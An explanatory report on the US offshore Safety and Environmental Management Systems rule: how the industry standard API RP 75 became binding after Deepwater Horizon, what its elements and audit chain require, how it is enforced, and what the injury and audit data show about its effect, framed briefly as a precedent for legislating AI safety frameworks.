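# The US offshore SEMS rule: how the voluntary standard API RP 75 became law, and what it shows about legislating AI safety frameworks

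## How a voluntary oil-industry standard became federal law

The Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule is a United States regulation that requires every company running oil, gas or sulphur operations in federal waters to write and follow a system for finding and controlling the hazards of its work. The core of the rule is Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), a document that the oil industry wrote for itself through the American Petroleum Institute (API). RP 75 was voluntary from 1993 until October 2010, when the government made it compulsory six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Lawmakers did something similar in 2025 and 2026 with the safety policies that AI developers had published voluntarily, which has drawn new interest to the SEMS rule.

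The rule applies on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal jurisdiction, where companies lease tracts from the government. It binds the operator, the company legally responsible for a lease or facility. The regulator counted 130 operators in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2009), the smallest with one platform complex and the largest with nearly 500 facilities. Operators hire contractors for most of the physical work, including drilling.

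The regulator is part of the Interior Department and has had four names. It was the Minerals Management Service (MMS) until 2010, then the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), and from October 2011 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). It became the Marine Minerals Administration in a merger on July 10, 2026. BOEMRE issued the 2010 rule, though later writers sometimes credit BSEE, which did not yet exist.

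API, founded in 1919, is the oil industry's trade association and main lobbyist. It published its first standard, on drill pipe threads, in 1924 and has produced nearly 700 since, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023), a scholarly chapter on API's conduct after the disaster.

### The industry writes the standard

Offshore regulation in the 1980s mostly covered hardware, with inspectors checking valves and alarms against a list. In 1989 the regulator asked the Marine Board, an advisory body of the National Research Council, to review this system, and the board reported that compliance with the regulations "did not equal safety". According to BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*, the regulator's history of the rule, the board found a "compliance mentality" in which operators worked to satisfy the inspector, which did little to make them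 look for unlisted hazards. That same year, an internal task force recommended that each operator be required to run a safety management program approved by the regulator.

A safety management system of this kind covers how a company organises work, including who may change a procedure, how crews learn of the change, and what happens after a near miss. The case for it is that many accidents have human and organisational causes. In 1997 the regulator cited estimates that such factors were at the root of up to 80 percent of accidents.

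On July 2, 1991, the regulator published the idea for comment, with ten components ranging from a management policy statement to accident investigation and record-keeping. Many commenters urged it to wait and let API write a voluntary standard first. API made the same request late that year, according to the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. The regulator agreed and joined the API subcommittee that drafted the standard, RP 75, which API published in May 1993. The Minerals Management Service wrote in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994) that RP 75 "generally captures our perception" of what a program should contain. The first edition did not cover drilling rigs, but API gave them more attention in a 1998 update.

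The 1994 notice also suspended rulemaking for two years while the regulator monitored how many companies adopted RP 75. It listed writing RP 75 into the regulations as one option if companies did not adopt it. When the two years ended, officials had seen written plans but too little evidence that they were being used in the field, so they added a year. In the Minerals Management Service's *MMS Needs More Data to Assess Safety and Environmental Management Program* (1996), the agency's director expected full implementation in the field "within the next year or two" if progress continued.

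The Minerals Management Service announced in *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997) that it would keep SEMP voluntary as long as adoption stayed satisfactory. After three annual surveys, interviews with twenty companies and questions to crews during inspections, it had concluded that the "vast majority" of operators were developing programs in earnest. It conceded that some operators would never join and reserved the right to regulate later.

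### From four elements to thirteen

The Minerals Management Service took up that option nine years later. Its advance notice, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur in the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (2006), asked for views on three courses before any rule text existed: leave RP 75 voluntary, require four of its elements, or require all of them. The agency received only eight comments. Four favoured requiring all the elements, three preferred a voluntary scheme but would accept the four elements as a fallback, and one wanted no mandate.

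In June 2009 the regulator proposed the middle course. Operators would have to analyze hazards, control changes to equipment and staffing ("management of change"), keep written operating procedures, and maintain critical equipment ("mechanical integrity"). Existing regulations did not specifically address these four elements. Of 1,443 incidents between 2001 and 2007, the regulator linked 481 to operating procedures, 475 to mechanical integrity, 185 to hazards analysis and 108 to management of change. It attributed only 25 to the failure of a safety device. These counts are decent evidence that problems with procedures and maintenance contributed to many incidents. They are weaker evidence that the proposed requirements would prevent incidents, because they do not compare accident rates between operators with and without such a program.

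The comment period closed in September 2009, with most commenters opposed. The proposal was still pending when the Deepwater Horizon exploded about fifty miles off Louisiana on April 20, 2010. The rig belonged to the contractor Transocean and was drilling the Macondo well for the operator, BP. Investigators later faulted BP's management of risk. Of the 126 people aboard, eleven died and seventeen were seriously injured. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 86 days and, according to the 2023 chapter, totaled more than 4.9 million barrels.

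The final rule followed on October 15, 2010, in BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). It took effect on November 15, and operators had a year from then, until November 15, 2011, to have programs in place. The four elements had become thirteen, the whole of RP 75. (Earlier notices spoke of twelve; the thirteenth is the "General" section, on the duties of management.)

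The blowout most likely created the political will for the rule, and having a finished standard let officials act quickly. The regulator had deferred to the industry on this question for nineteen years, but stopped within six months of the explosion. However, BOEMRE's *SEMS Fact Sheet* points out that the proposal predated the blowout, and BOEMRE attributed the wider scope to commenters who had asked for all of RP 75. It cited the disaster as a reminder of the risks, while noting that the cause was still under investigation.

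### The dispute over the mandate

The regulator had received 61 sets of comments on the 2009 proposal, and most commenters argued that programs should stay voluntary. They said that the industry's safety record was excellent and that a mandate would remove each company's flexibility to fit a program to its own operations. They also expected a lot of new paperwork. API added that a detailed written plan would not by itself improve performance. Several commenters pointed out that as recently as 2003 the regulator had judged the voluntary program to be working well.

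As a compromise, some proposed that the government require programs only from operators with poor records, an idea the regulator itself had suggested in 1994, or exempt companies that already had a good program. BOEMRE rejected both options, saying that the aim was to lower risk everywhere and that past performance did not establish which operators posed a risk.

BOEMRE replied mainly with figures on uptake. It wrote that operators accounting for 98 percent of production had reported having a program in 1998, that "this number" had fallen to approximately 60 percent by 2006, and that only 54 percent of operators had one as of 2009. The first and last figures don't by themselves show that the voluntary scheme was collapsing, because the 98 percent is a share of oil and gas produced, while the 54 percent is a share of companies, most of them small.

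The 60 percent figure for 2006 is more likely a share of operators, although BOEMRE's wording makes it a share of production. The only source BOEMRE cited was a web page whose address identifies it as the 1998 survey. According to the regulator's 2009 proposal, all 13 of the largest producers had programs. Each produced at least 10 million barrels of oil equivalent a year, and the top of the range was above 300 million. The 60 operators without a reported program were 12 mid-sized companies producing under 10 million barrels each and 48 small ones producing under 1 million each. These limits imply that the companies with programs accounted for at least 73 percent of production, and probably a good deal more. One commenter quoted a similar share of operators, 56 percent (73 of 130).

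The 54 percent is the average number of operators that voluntarily reported a program between 1996 and 2006 (70) as a share of 130 operators, so it is not really a figure for 2009. The regulator acknowledged in the Federal Register that some of the other 60 might have had unreported programs, and it suspected the true number was higher.

The record therefore does not establish a decline, but it was enough for BOEMRE's purpose. It supports the narrower point that well over a decade of encouragement had led every large operator to adopt the standard but had left out many small ones, which only a mandate would reach.

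### What the regulator expected it to cost

BOEMRE estimated the cost per operator for three classes of operators. It estimated that the largest operators would have no set-up costs, because all of them reportedly had programs already.

| Operator's activity | Yearly production (barrels of oil equivalent) | Operators reporting a program | Set-up from nothing | Set-up from a partial program | Yearly maintenance |
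|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 million or more | 13 of 13 | none | none | $1,665,000 |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 million | 29 of 41 | $365,000 | $100,000 | $225,000 |
| Low | under 1 million | 28 of 76 | $147,000 | $43,000 | $80,000 |

The rule also lists a "total" of $655,000 for implementation and $1,970,000 for yearly maintenance, but these totals count only one company of each kind. Multiplying the maintenance figures by the 2009 count of operators gives about $37 million a year. The proposal had estimated the yearly cost of its four elements at about $8 million. The estimate rose partly because the final rule added nine elements, and partly because BOEMRE interviewed operators and vendors after commenters called the first estimates far too low. For comparison, the regulator cited a single 1987 blowout that cost $274 million.

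In its proposal, the regulator wrote that it did not want programs to become "a paperwork exercise". But it also assumed that many small operators could comply by buying a generic template from a vendor for about $2,500, without spending a further $10,000 to adapt it to their own facilities. A company using an unadapted template would probably not have to think about its own hazards.

### How a private document becomes binding

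BOEMRE made RP 75 binding through incorporation by reference, which means citing an outside document in the regulations instead of copying its text into them. In its latest update of the offshore standards, BSEE (2026) explains the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The agency chooses a published standard. Federal policy pushes it to do so: the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act tells agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and BOEMRE cited the act as a reason for adopting RP 75 whole.
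2. In the Federal Register, the agency identifies the document by title, edition, date, publisher and number, summarises it, and explains how interested people can obtain it.
3. The Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation. For RP 75 the approval took effect on November 15, 2010.
4. The agency adds the document to a master list, section 250.198 of the offshore regulations, and a separate section tells operators what to do with it. For RP 75 that is section 250.1900, under which an operator's program "must address" the standard, as eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2011) records.

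From then on, the standard has the same legal force as any other regulation. The offshore regulator uses this technique routinely. It had incorporated 95 standards by 2006 and 125 by mid-2026.

The regulation incorporates all of RP 75 but prevails where the two conflict. BOEMRE used that priority to keep some control over a standard it had not written. For example, it adopted RP 75's definitions "except as revised in the final rule" and added its own requirements on records, contractors and audits. Some industry commenters had wanted any mandate to simply cite RP 75, without the government's own wording, so that companies already following the standard would not have to rebuild their programs.

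Public access is a weak point. Anyone can read the regulation for free, but it does not reproduce RP 75, which API publishes and sells. The agency only has to show that the standard is "reasonably available".

### The law keeps the old edition

Incorporation covers only the edition that the regulation cites, so a newer edition has no legal force until the agency goes through rulemaking again. BOEMRE cited the third edition, which API had issued in May 2004 and reaffirmed in 2008. On December 4, 2019, API (2019) announced a fourth edition, reorganised into 14 elements. It gives more weight to human performance and more guidance on how companies working together should divide the management of risk. It is also meant to be usable by contractors, who do most of the industry's work.

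Fixing the edition in law prevents API from changing a federal regulation by revising its own document. This was already a concern in 2010. In *Lessons Learned*, part of its report on the disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that lobbying compromised API's reliability in setting drilling-safety standards. Industry officials had told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. A fixed edition protects the public from a weaker successor but also keeps a better one out of the regulation.

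The regulator has been slow to use the remedy it has. According to an undated passage on BSEE's history page, the agency has yet to begin a formal evaluation of the fourth edition, though it will consider proposals from individual operators who want to adjust their programs along its lines. On June 10, 2026, BSEE published an update of its incorporated standards, effective August 10, that added 23 documents and updated the references to 40 more. Most concern the measurement of oil and gas volumes. The safety documents cover integrity management, offshore structures, bolting and metallurgy, and well workovers, but BSEE's summary lists no standard on safety management. The third edition of RP 75, by then 22 years old, therefore still appears to be the binding text.

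## What the rule requires and who checks compliance

A SEMS program must now contain seventeen elements, and an operator that follows RP 75 has covered thirteen of them. The regulator added the other four in a second rule, SEMS II, which took effect in June 2013 and gave workers a larger role in the program. The binding text is Subpart S of the offshore regulations, which eCFR reproduces as it stood on August 14, 2026. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated the incorporated standards that summer, but changed only the wording of citations in Subpart S.

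Operators must write a program, put it into practice and produce it on request. They do not need the regulator to approve it before work begins. The program's elements fall into five groups.

| Purpose | Elements | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and information | General; safety and environmental information; recordkeeping | Set goals, supply resources, review the program at least once a year, keep design data such as pressure limits |
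| Finding hazards in advance | Hazards analysis; management of change; pre-startup review | Look for dangers in existing operations, in every planned change, and in new or significantly modified facilities |
| Doing the work | Operating procedures; safe work practices; training; mechanical integrity | Write instructions, choose competent contractors, train everyone, inspect and test critical equipment |
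| Responding and correcting | Emergency response and control; investigation of incidents; auditing | Hold realistic drills, investigate serious incidents and near misses, fix what auditors find |
| The workers' part (SEMS II) | Stop work authority; ultimate work authority; employee participation plan; reporting unsafe working conditions | Let anyone halt dangerous work, name one person in charge, consult employees, post reporting instructions |

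Stop work authority gives everyone on a facility, including contractors, the right and duty to halt or refuse a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. One designated person holds ultimate work authority and decides when work may resume. If a drilling rig is attached to a platform, one person must hold that authority over both.

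These additions were plausibly needed. A few weeks before the blowout, Transocean had commissioned a survey of its crews, including the one on the Deepwater Horizon. According to the National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report on the disaster, 46 percent of respondents believed that some of their colleagues feared punishment for reporting a danger. SEMS II requires that workers be able to stop a job "without fear of reprisal". In *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, still found the protection against retaliation inadequate. It also objected that workers do not elect safety representatives and that the participation plan leaves out contractors, since management only has to consult its own employees.

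### Hazards analysis and management of change

The rule requires operators to look for hazards at two scales, one of which is the facility, covered by a hazards analysis. This analysis must address the dangers of the operation, previous incidents, the technology that controls the dangers, and the possible effects on people and the environment if that technology fails. The people who perform it need experience in both the operation and the method of analysis. One analysis can serve several simple, nearly identical facilities once the operator has checked for local differences. The operator must keep the analysis current for as long as the operation lasts. Operators "should" make sure that someone resolves the analysis's recommendations, which is softer wording than the "must" used in most of Subpart S.

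A job safety analysis (JSA) breaks a single task into steps, lists the hazards of each step, and records what the crew will do about them. The crew's immediate supervisor must conduct it, everyone on the job must sign it, and the person in charge of the facility must approve it before work starts. The person in charge of a recurring job can skip a new JSA only if the people, procedures, equipment and conditions have stayed the same.

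Management of change applies when an operator alters equipment, operating procedures, personnel, materials or operating conditions. Swapping a part for one with the same performance is exempt as "replacement in kind". The operator must review any other change before making it, under a written procedure that covers the technical basis for the change, the time needed, who in management approves it, and its impact on safety, health and the environment.

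### An illustration: replacing a pump

In a hypothetical case, an operator wants to replace the pump that injects a corrosion inhibitor into a producing well. The new pump runs at a higher pressure, and a contractor's crew will install it. This example leaves out any permits that other offshore regulations might require.

1. **Is it a change?** A pump with the same capabilities would be replacement in kind. The higher pressure means that management of change applies.
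2. **Technical basis.** The operator's engineers record why the well needs more pressure and whether the pipes and valves can take it.
3. **Impact review.** They consider what would happen if a line burst and sprayed the chemical over workers or into the sea. They also revise the facility's hazards analysis, which has to match current operations.
4. **Approval.** A manager approves the change and the time allotted for it. Nobody may install the pump before the review is finished.
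5. **Procedures and training.** The operator revises and dates the operating procedure. It tells everyone whose work the new pump affects, including contractors, and trains them before startup.
6. **Job safety analysis.** The crew's supervisor goes through the installation step by step: isolate the line, release the pressure, remove the old pump, connect the new one. An old JSA for routine pump swaps will not do, because the equipment is different. The crew sign, and then the person in charge of the facility signs.
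7. **A worker stops the job.** Just before the first test, a contract worker sees that one hose has a lower pressure rating than the new pump. She calls a stop and the crew obeys. The holder of ultimate work authority lets work resume only after deciding that the danger is gone, and someone records the decision in writing.

The rule requires these steps and, in several cases, specifies who must sign and what must happen first. It also requires the operator to keep the change records and the JSA for two years. The operator chooses the form of the review, the method for judging the impact, the seniority of the approving manager and the content of the training. The rule sets no level of acceptable risk, so the operator decides that too. Scholars call this management-based regulation, because the law requires a firm to make a plan and follow it but leaves the substance largely to the firm. A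 careless engineer could complete steps two to five on paper without checking the hose.

### Who is bound

Contractors do 80 percent or more of offshore work, according to Schleifstein (2023), who covered a National Academies study for the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. He also reported the study's finding that BSEE cannot legally require contractors to follow the SEMS rule, because its authority extends only to the leaseholder or operator.

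The rule covers contractors indirectly, by placing duties on the operator. Before hiring a contractor, the operator must evaluate its safety record and environmental performance and make sure it has its own written safe work practices. The two must also document an agreement on safety policies before work begins. The operator must then verify the contractor's skills and training, warn it of known hazards, periodically evaluate its workers' performance and keep a log of their injuries. Caterers, cleaners and other providers of domestic services are exempt.

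This gives contractors a commercial reason to behave well, but the SEMS rule does not require a contractor that owns a rig to show the government how it controls the risk of a major accident there, where the danger is often greatest. Transocean was such a contractor. It owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed nine of the eleven people who died. The Chemical Safety Board found that in British waters Transocean would have been the "duty holder", with primary legal responsibility for safe operations on the rig, while BP would have answered for the design of the well. Norway would have required Transocean to have a safety management system and held BP ultimately responsible if Transocean failed to provide one.

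BSEE tried to narrow the gap by citing contractors directly when their workers broke other safety regulations. In March 2013 it cited the drilling companies Nabors and Ensco, among others. The International Association of Drilling Contractors had objected in 2012 that holding contractors liable in this way created "a whole new area of ambiguity". In September 2015 an Interior Department appeals board sided with BSEE in a case brought by the contractor Island Operating. It held that BSEE could penalise "any person" who violated the offshore statute or its regulations, relying on a provision that makes whoever performs a regulated activity jointly responsible for compliance. Island Operating could still challenge the ruling in federal court. Citing a contractor for a particular violation is also a much smaller power than requiring it to run a safety management system, and the 2023 study found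 that this requirement was missing.

In November 2013, API issued a voluntary guide to "bridging documents", in which an operator and its drilling contractor write down who is responsible for what. The Board considered the guide useful but pointed out that the regulator does not review these documents, so nobody can reliably tell how many companies follow the guide.

### The chain of audits

Under the 2010 rule, operators could audit their programs with their own staff. The first audits varied so much in method, scope and format that BSEE could not judge whether many of the programs were working, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*. SEMS II replaced the option to self-audit with a chain of approvals.

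The regulator approves an accreditation body, which in turn accredits audit service providers, outside firms with qualified auditors. By 2023 the regulator had approved only one such body, the Center for Offshore Safety (COS), which API created in March 2011 and the regulator approved in 2015. COS had five accredited firms in March 2021. The operator hires one of these firms for its audit. The audit team leader must come from the firm and have no affiliation with the operator, but the other members may be the operator's own employees.

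An operator must have its program audited within two years of starting it and every three years after that. It must send the regulator an audit plan at least 30 days before each audit, and the regulator can change the list of facilities to be visited. Within 60 days after the audit ends, the operator must submit a report of the findings and a corrective action plan that names the person responsible for fixing each deficiency. The regulator can reject the plan if the schedule is too slow or the remedy inadequate, and it can later check that the operator carried it out. For exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the operator needs an audit in every year it drills, and each audit must cover every facility in operation.

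The regulator can also visit a facility, either at random or because of poor performance, to test whether the crew follow the program. If an inspection or accident raises concerns, it can order an additional audit at the operator's expense or conduct one with its own staff.

These arrangements may change. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned proposal, SEMS III, that would replace the third edition of RP 75 with the fourth, cover the cybersecurity of operational controls and update the audit requirements. Another item on the agenda would make future offshore regulations, presumably including SEMS III, expire after five years unless the department renewed them. Neither item had changed Subpart S by August 2026.

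### Penalties and their use

When a program does not meet the rule's requirements, the regulator can issue an "incident of noncompliance", a formal citation that tells the operator what to correct. It can also impose civil penalties, or begin proceedings to put a company on probation or disqualify it from operating on the outer continental shelf. The regulator can also use its general powers to order a facility to shut down.

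The clearest case of enforcement came in November 2013, at the deadline for the first audits, when BSEE cited twelve operators. It ordered five to halt operations because they had submitted neither audit plans nor audits. The other seven had not completed their audits on time, and BSEE told them to finish and to submit copies of their programs. BSEE was evidently willing to use a severe sanction to make operators carry out audits.

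There is much less evidence that BSEE penalises bad programs. Its 2019 policy on SEMS oversight and enforcement limits citations to listed cases, most of which concern a missing audit plan, audit report, corrective action plan or other required document. *Organizational Responses* notes that BSEE publishes its citations without the reasons for them, so outsiders cannot count how many involved SEMS or how often the regulator has ordered extra audits.

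The National Academies' 2012 report *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* warned that penalising companies over documentation would teach them to produce documents, which is a respectable argument for light enforcement. But a policy that reserves citations mostly for missing paperwork does not follow that advice very well. An operator that files a complete but superficial audit on time seems to run little risk of a formal penalty.

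### How independent the checkers are

The National Commission had recommended a different kind of industry safety body from COS, modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO inspects every plant itself every two years, using teams of about twenty people from its own staff and other utilities. It grades each plant, and its president reads out the grades to the assembled chief executives. The industry's insurer charges lower premiums for plants with top grades.

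The Commission thought that an oil-industry equivalent had to operate apart from API. It called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution" because API works by consensus among its members and lobbies for them. The industry still put COS inside API, which approves COS's board members, charter and annual plans and reviews the work it publishes. COS accredits the auditors, and it also wrote three of the standards that SEMS II incorporated, including the criteria for accreditation.

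The case for COS is mostly practical. The Commission itself accepted that government would probably never match the industry's technical expertise, partly because it cannot pay the same salaries. When the regulator asked in 2006 who should verify safety plans, most commenters preferred a third party because they doubted that the regulator had enough staff. In a 2017 memorandum, BSEE credited COS's accreditation program with making audits and reports more consistent, which was the regulator's most urgent need. The regulator can also audit the accreditation body, although *Organizational Responses* notes that the rule provides no penalties to use against it.

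Another worry is that auditors depend on the companies they audit for repeat business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Subpart S defines an audit service provider as an "independent third-party organization" and bars the team leader from any affiliation with the operator, so *Organizational Responses* goes too far in stating that the rule doesn't require auditors to be independent of operators. But the chapter is right that the rule requires procedures against conflicts of interest between COS and the auditors it accredits, and not between auditors and operators.

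The 2012 committee, by contrast, concluded that a "truly independent internal audit" could work better than an outside one, because people who know an operation find more of its problems and managers take their own auditors' findings more seriously. The committee used "independent" to mean that the audit team came from elsewhere in the company and had no part in running the facility or meeting its targets. A COS representative told the committee that if third-party audits became mandatory, his company would continue its internal audits and treat the outside one as an extra regulatory requirement.

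This argument is strongest for companies such as ExxonMobil and Shell, which can staff a separate audit team. The committee acknowledged that many small operators can't do this and would need outsiders, ideally with someone from the company on the team. SEMS II required every operator to use outside auditors but allowed company employees to join them. That seems reasonable for a regulator that had just failed to make sense of the operators' own audits, though the largest companies may be paying for audits from which they learn little.

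The critics agree more about the regulator's own role. The Chemical Safety Board warned that the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" if BSEE did not independently assess the quality of the audits. The committee preferred internal audits but also wanted BSEE to hire trained auditors, spot-check the operators' audits and repeat some of them in full. COS's ties to API and the auditors' commercial position would matter less under a regulator with the staff and the will to do that.

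### Leasing and safety under one agency again

After the blowout, the Interior Department split the MMS so that the officials who policed offshore safety would not answer to those who leased tracts or collected revenue. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum partly reversed the split. His Order 3451, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merged BSEE, the safety regulator, with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing. Revenue collection remains in a separate office. All existing regulations stay in force, and the order lists mandatory SEMS programs among the reforms it preserves.

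The department gave efficiency as its main reason. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and oversaw the same nearly 2,000 leases and 1,300 structures, often from the same buildings. The department also argued that reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster had traced the root causes mainly to company failures, not to how the MMS was organised.

Critics dispute the second argument. Two days before the order, senior Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to examine whether the merger was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety oversight. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), a Politico article republished by Jared Huffman's office, reports the request and quotes the 2011 federal investigation, which found that combining leasing and safety had caused "internal tensions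 and a confusion of goals" and left the agency more open to outside pressure. The investigation's leader called the new plan "exceedingly reckless". *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports similar warnings from other former investigators. Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, was less alarmed and thought a well-designed agency could still focus on safety.

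The 2011 finding concerned how well the government was placed to catch companies' failures. The department does not answer it by saying that those failures were the main cause of the blowout, though that is probably true. Staffing may matter as much as structure. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent, while Burgum told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and would find savings in communications, technology and personnel offices. The order gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure, including the lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on what has been done to expand and modernise inspections.

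## Whether the rule has made offshore work safer

Every offshore operator now has a SEMS program, and workers are injured less often than in 2010. It is much harder to tell how much the rule contributed, or whether it has made another disaster like Deepwater Horizon less likely.

### The voluntary standard at Deepwater Horizon

Like the other large producers, BP already had a safety management system when the Macondo well blew out. It had been introducing a company-wide operating management system after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed fifteen workers in 2005. Transocean had its own system, as international maritime rules require for a seagoing rig. RP 75 had also covered such rigs since its 1998 update.

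These systems failed to control some of the decisions that mattered most. The National Commission found that BP reviewed changes to a well's design under management of change, but usually not changes made to drilling procedures in the last weeks and days. At Macondo, BP's team kept revising the procedure for closing up the well until production could begin, without a formal risk analysis. The crew then misread a pressure test that showed the cement had not sealed the well. Neither BP nor Transocean, the rig's owner, had an internal procedure for running or interpreting the test, and neither had formally trained its staff to do so. A working SEMS program should have caught these failures, since RP 75 covers management of change, operating procedures and training.

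Both companies were better at preventing ordinary injuries than major accidents. Executives were aboard on the day of the explosion partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) reports that some investigators credited the companies with strong programs to prevent occupational injuries, such as those from falls and dropped loads, but found that they had neglected the risk of a major accident.

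RP 75 was weak on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and large releases. ABSG Consulting's *Process Safety Assessment* (2015), a study for BSEE, recommended more guidance on human error, on performance indicators, and on maintaining the "barriers" that stand between a hazard and an accident. Some barriers depend on human action, such as reading a pressure test correctly. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) points out that RP 75's third edition does not discuss how to manage barriers of this kind.

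BP already had most of what RP 75 required on paper, so making the standard compulsory added little there. The mandate could still add outside pressure through audits, deadlines for corrections and a regulator able to stop work. How much it helps prevent disasters depends on whether these measures expose gaps like the ones at Macondo.

### What the audits have found

Auditors review the program in the operator's offices and then visit 15 percent of the operator's facilities, where they interview workers and watch them work. They record deficiencies, opportunities for improvement and good practices. BSEE sorts the deficiencies by whether the operator failed to set up a policy, to carry it out, or to monitor and update it. BSEE (2024) compared the four completed audit cycles.

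| Audit cycle | Reports | Deficiencies per audit | Not properly set up | Not carried out | Not monitored or updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 87 | no usable figure | – | – | – |
| 2014–2017 | 60 | 9.4 | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| 2017–2020 | 52 | 9.2 | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| 2020–2023 | 50 | 7.8 | 27% | 44% | 30% |

The first audit cycle showed little except that nearly all operators had begun implementing SEMS. BSEE (2014) judged the reports unsuitable for statistical analysis, partly because some operators feared that any recorded fault would count against them. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* reports that in the second cycle, 47 percent of findings were deficiencies, 28 percent were opportunities for improvement and 25 percent were good practices.

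By the third audit cycle, operators mostly had written policies but struggled to follow them. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations* (2020) attributed over 60 percent of deficiencies to five elements: safe work practices, mechanical integrity, hazards analysis, operating procedures and management of change. Auditors found worn hoses still in service, broken gauges, and well casing tests run below the required pressure.

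The same five elements accounted for most of the deficiencies in the fourth cycle, and BSEE concluded that progress had stalled. Between the second and fourth cycles, deficiencies in the other twelve elements fell from 4.8 to 2.9 per audit, while those in these five rose slightly from 4.7 to 4.9. Four of the five are the elements that the regulator singled out in its 2009 proposal because it had linked them to many incidents.

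BSEE's averages for the fourth cycle are inconsistent, so they should be used with caution. The overall average is given as 7.8 deficiencies, which is lower than the averages in the same analysis for both deepwater operators (9.5) and the others (11.5). An overall average has to fall between the averages of its groups.

Operators often correct the immediate problem without addressing its cause. In the third audit cycle, about 40 percent of corrective actions were simple corrections, such as adding a missing check box to a form, and only 5 to 20 percent, depending on the element, addressed underlying causes. In the fourth cycle, one operator removed lifting slings with unreadable identification tags from the platform, which eliminated the immediate danger but did not explain how the slings had stayed in use. Three audits found that operators had not corrected deficiencies from earlier audits.

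The audits also largely miss drilling rigs. Auditors had never visited 24 of the 48 rigs and related vessels active in early 2023, and had visited only 13 in the latest audit cycle. By contrast, they had visited about 84 percent of production facilities in water deeper than 200 meters. Many rigs stay only for a short contract. Operators argue that a newly arrived rig has few records to audit and that a departing one is not worth auditing, and BSEE doubts that the current rule lets it require audits of these rigs. This gap is serious because the Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig.

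Even a complete set of audits would measure only whether operators do what the rule and their own programs require, not the chance of an accident. A missing revision date and an uninspected safety device each count as one deficiency, and a long list of deficiencies may reflect a careful auditor rather than a dangerous platform. The number of companies has also fallen, mostly through mergers, so some of the fall in deficiencies may come from weaker operators disappearing. BSEE said in 2017 that it would compare audit findings with incident records, but *Organizational Responses* described that work as still pending.

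### Injuries, fires and losses of well control

The best measure of injuries is the DART rate, which covers injuries and illnesses that lead to days away from work, restricted duty or a job transfer. BSEE expresses it per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The figures below combine BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) with 2025 counts from its *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) and its *Offshore Incident Statistics*. SEMS programs became compulsory in November 2011.

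| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART cases per 200,000 hours | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Fires | 130 | 106 | 92 | 84 | 160 | 182 |
| Fires per platform or active rig | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.109 | – |
| Losses of well control | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses of well control per million drilling hours | 0.059 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0 | 0 |

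The DART rate fell by more than a third between 2011 and 2015 and then stayed near 0.3 until 2024, leaving aside 2020 to 2022, when some operators included Covid cases. The 2025 figure is a clear improvement, but it covers only one year.

The trend before the rule is harder to interpret because reporting was voluntary until 2010. The rate fell from 0.59 in 2004 to 0.25 in 2009, then rose to 0.45 in 2010, according to the regulator's *Incident Rates for 2004 - 2010*. The companies that reported in 2009 accounted for only 47 percent of production, compared with about 84 percent in 2010. The voluntary figures probably excluded many operators with worse records, so they are a poor baseline.

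Fires per platform or rig roughly tripled between 2010 and 2024, mostly because the number of platforms fell from about 3,400 to 1,400. The number of fires rose by less than a quarter, and some of that rise may reflect broader reporting, since BSEE told operators in 2019 that soot, charring or a smell could be evidence of a reportable fire. In 2024, 64 percent of reported fires had no visible flame and 2 percent were in the most serious class.

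A loss of well control is an uncontrolled flow of fluid from or within a well, and most are far less serious than Macondo. There were between zero and seven a year from 2010 to 2025. The rate per drilling hour peaked in 2021 at nearly four times the 2010 figure, stayed close to that for two more years and then dropped to zero. BSEE (2025) recorded 5 losses for 247 new wells in 2011 and 5 for 132 in 2023. The hourly rate in 2010 was lower than average, although Macondo, the largest offshore oil spill in American history, happened that year.

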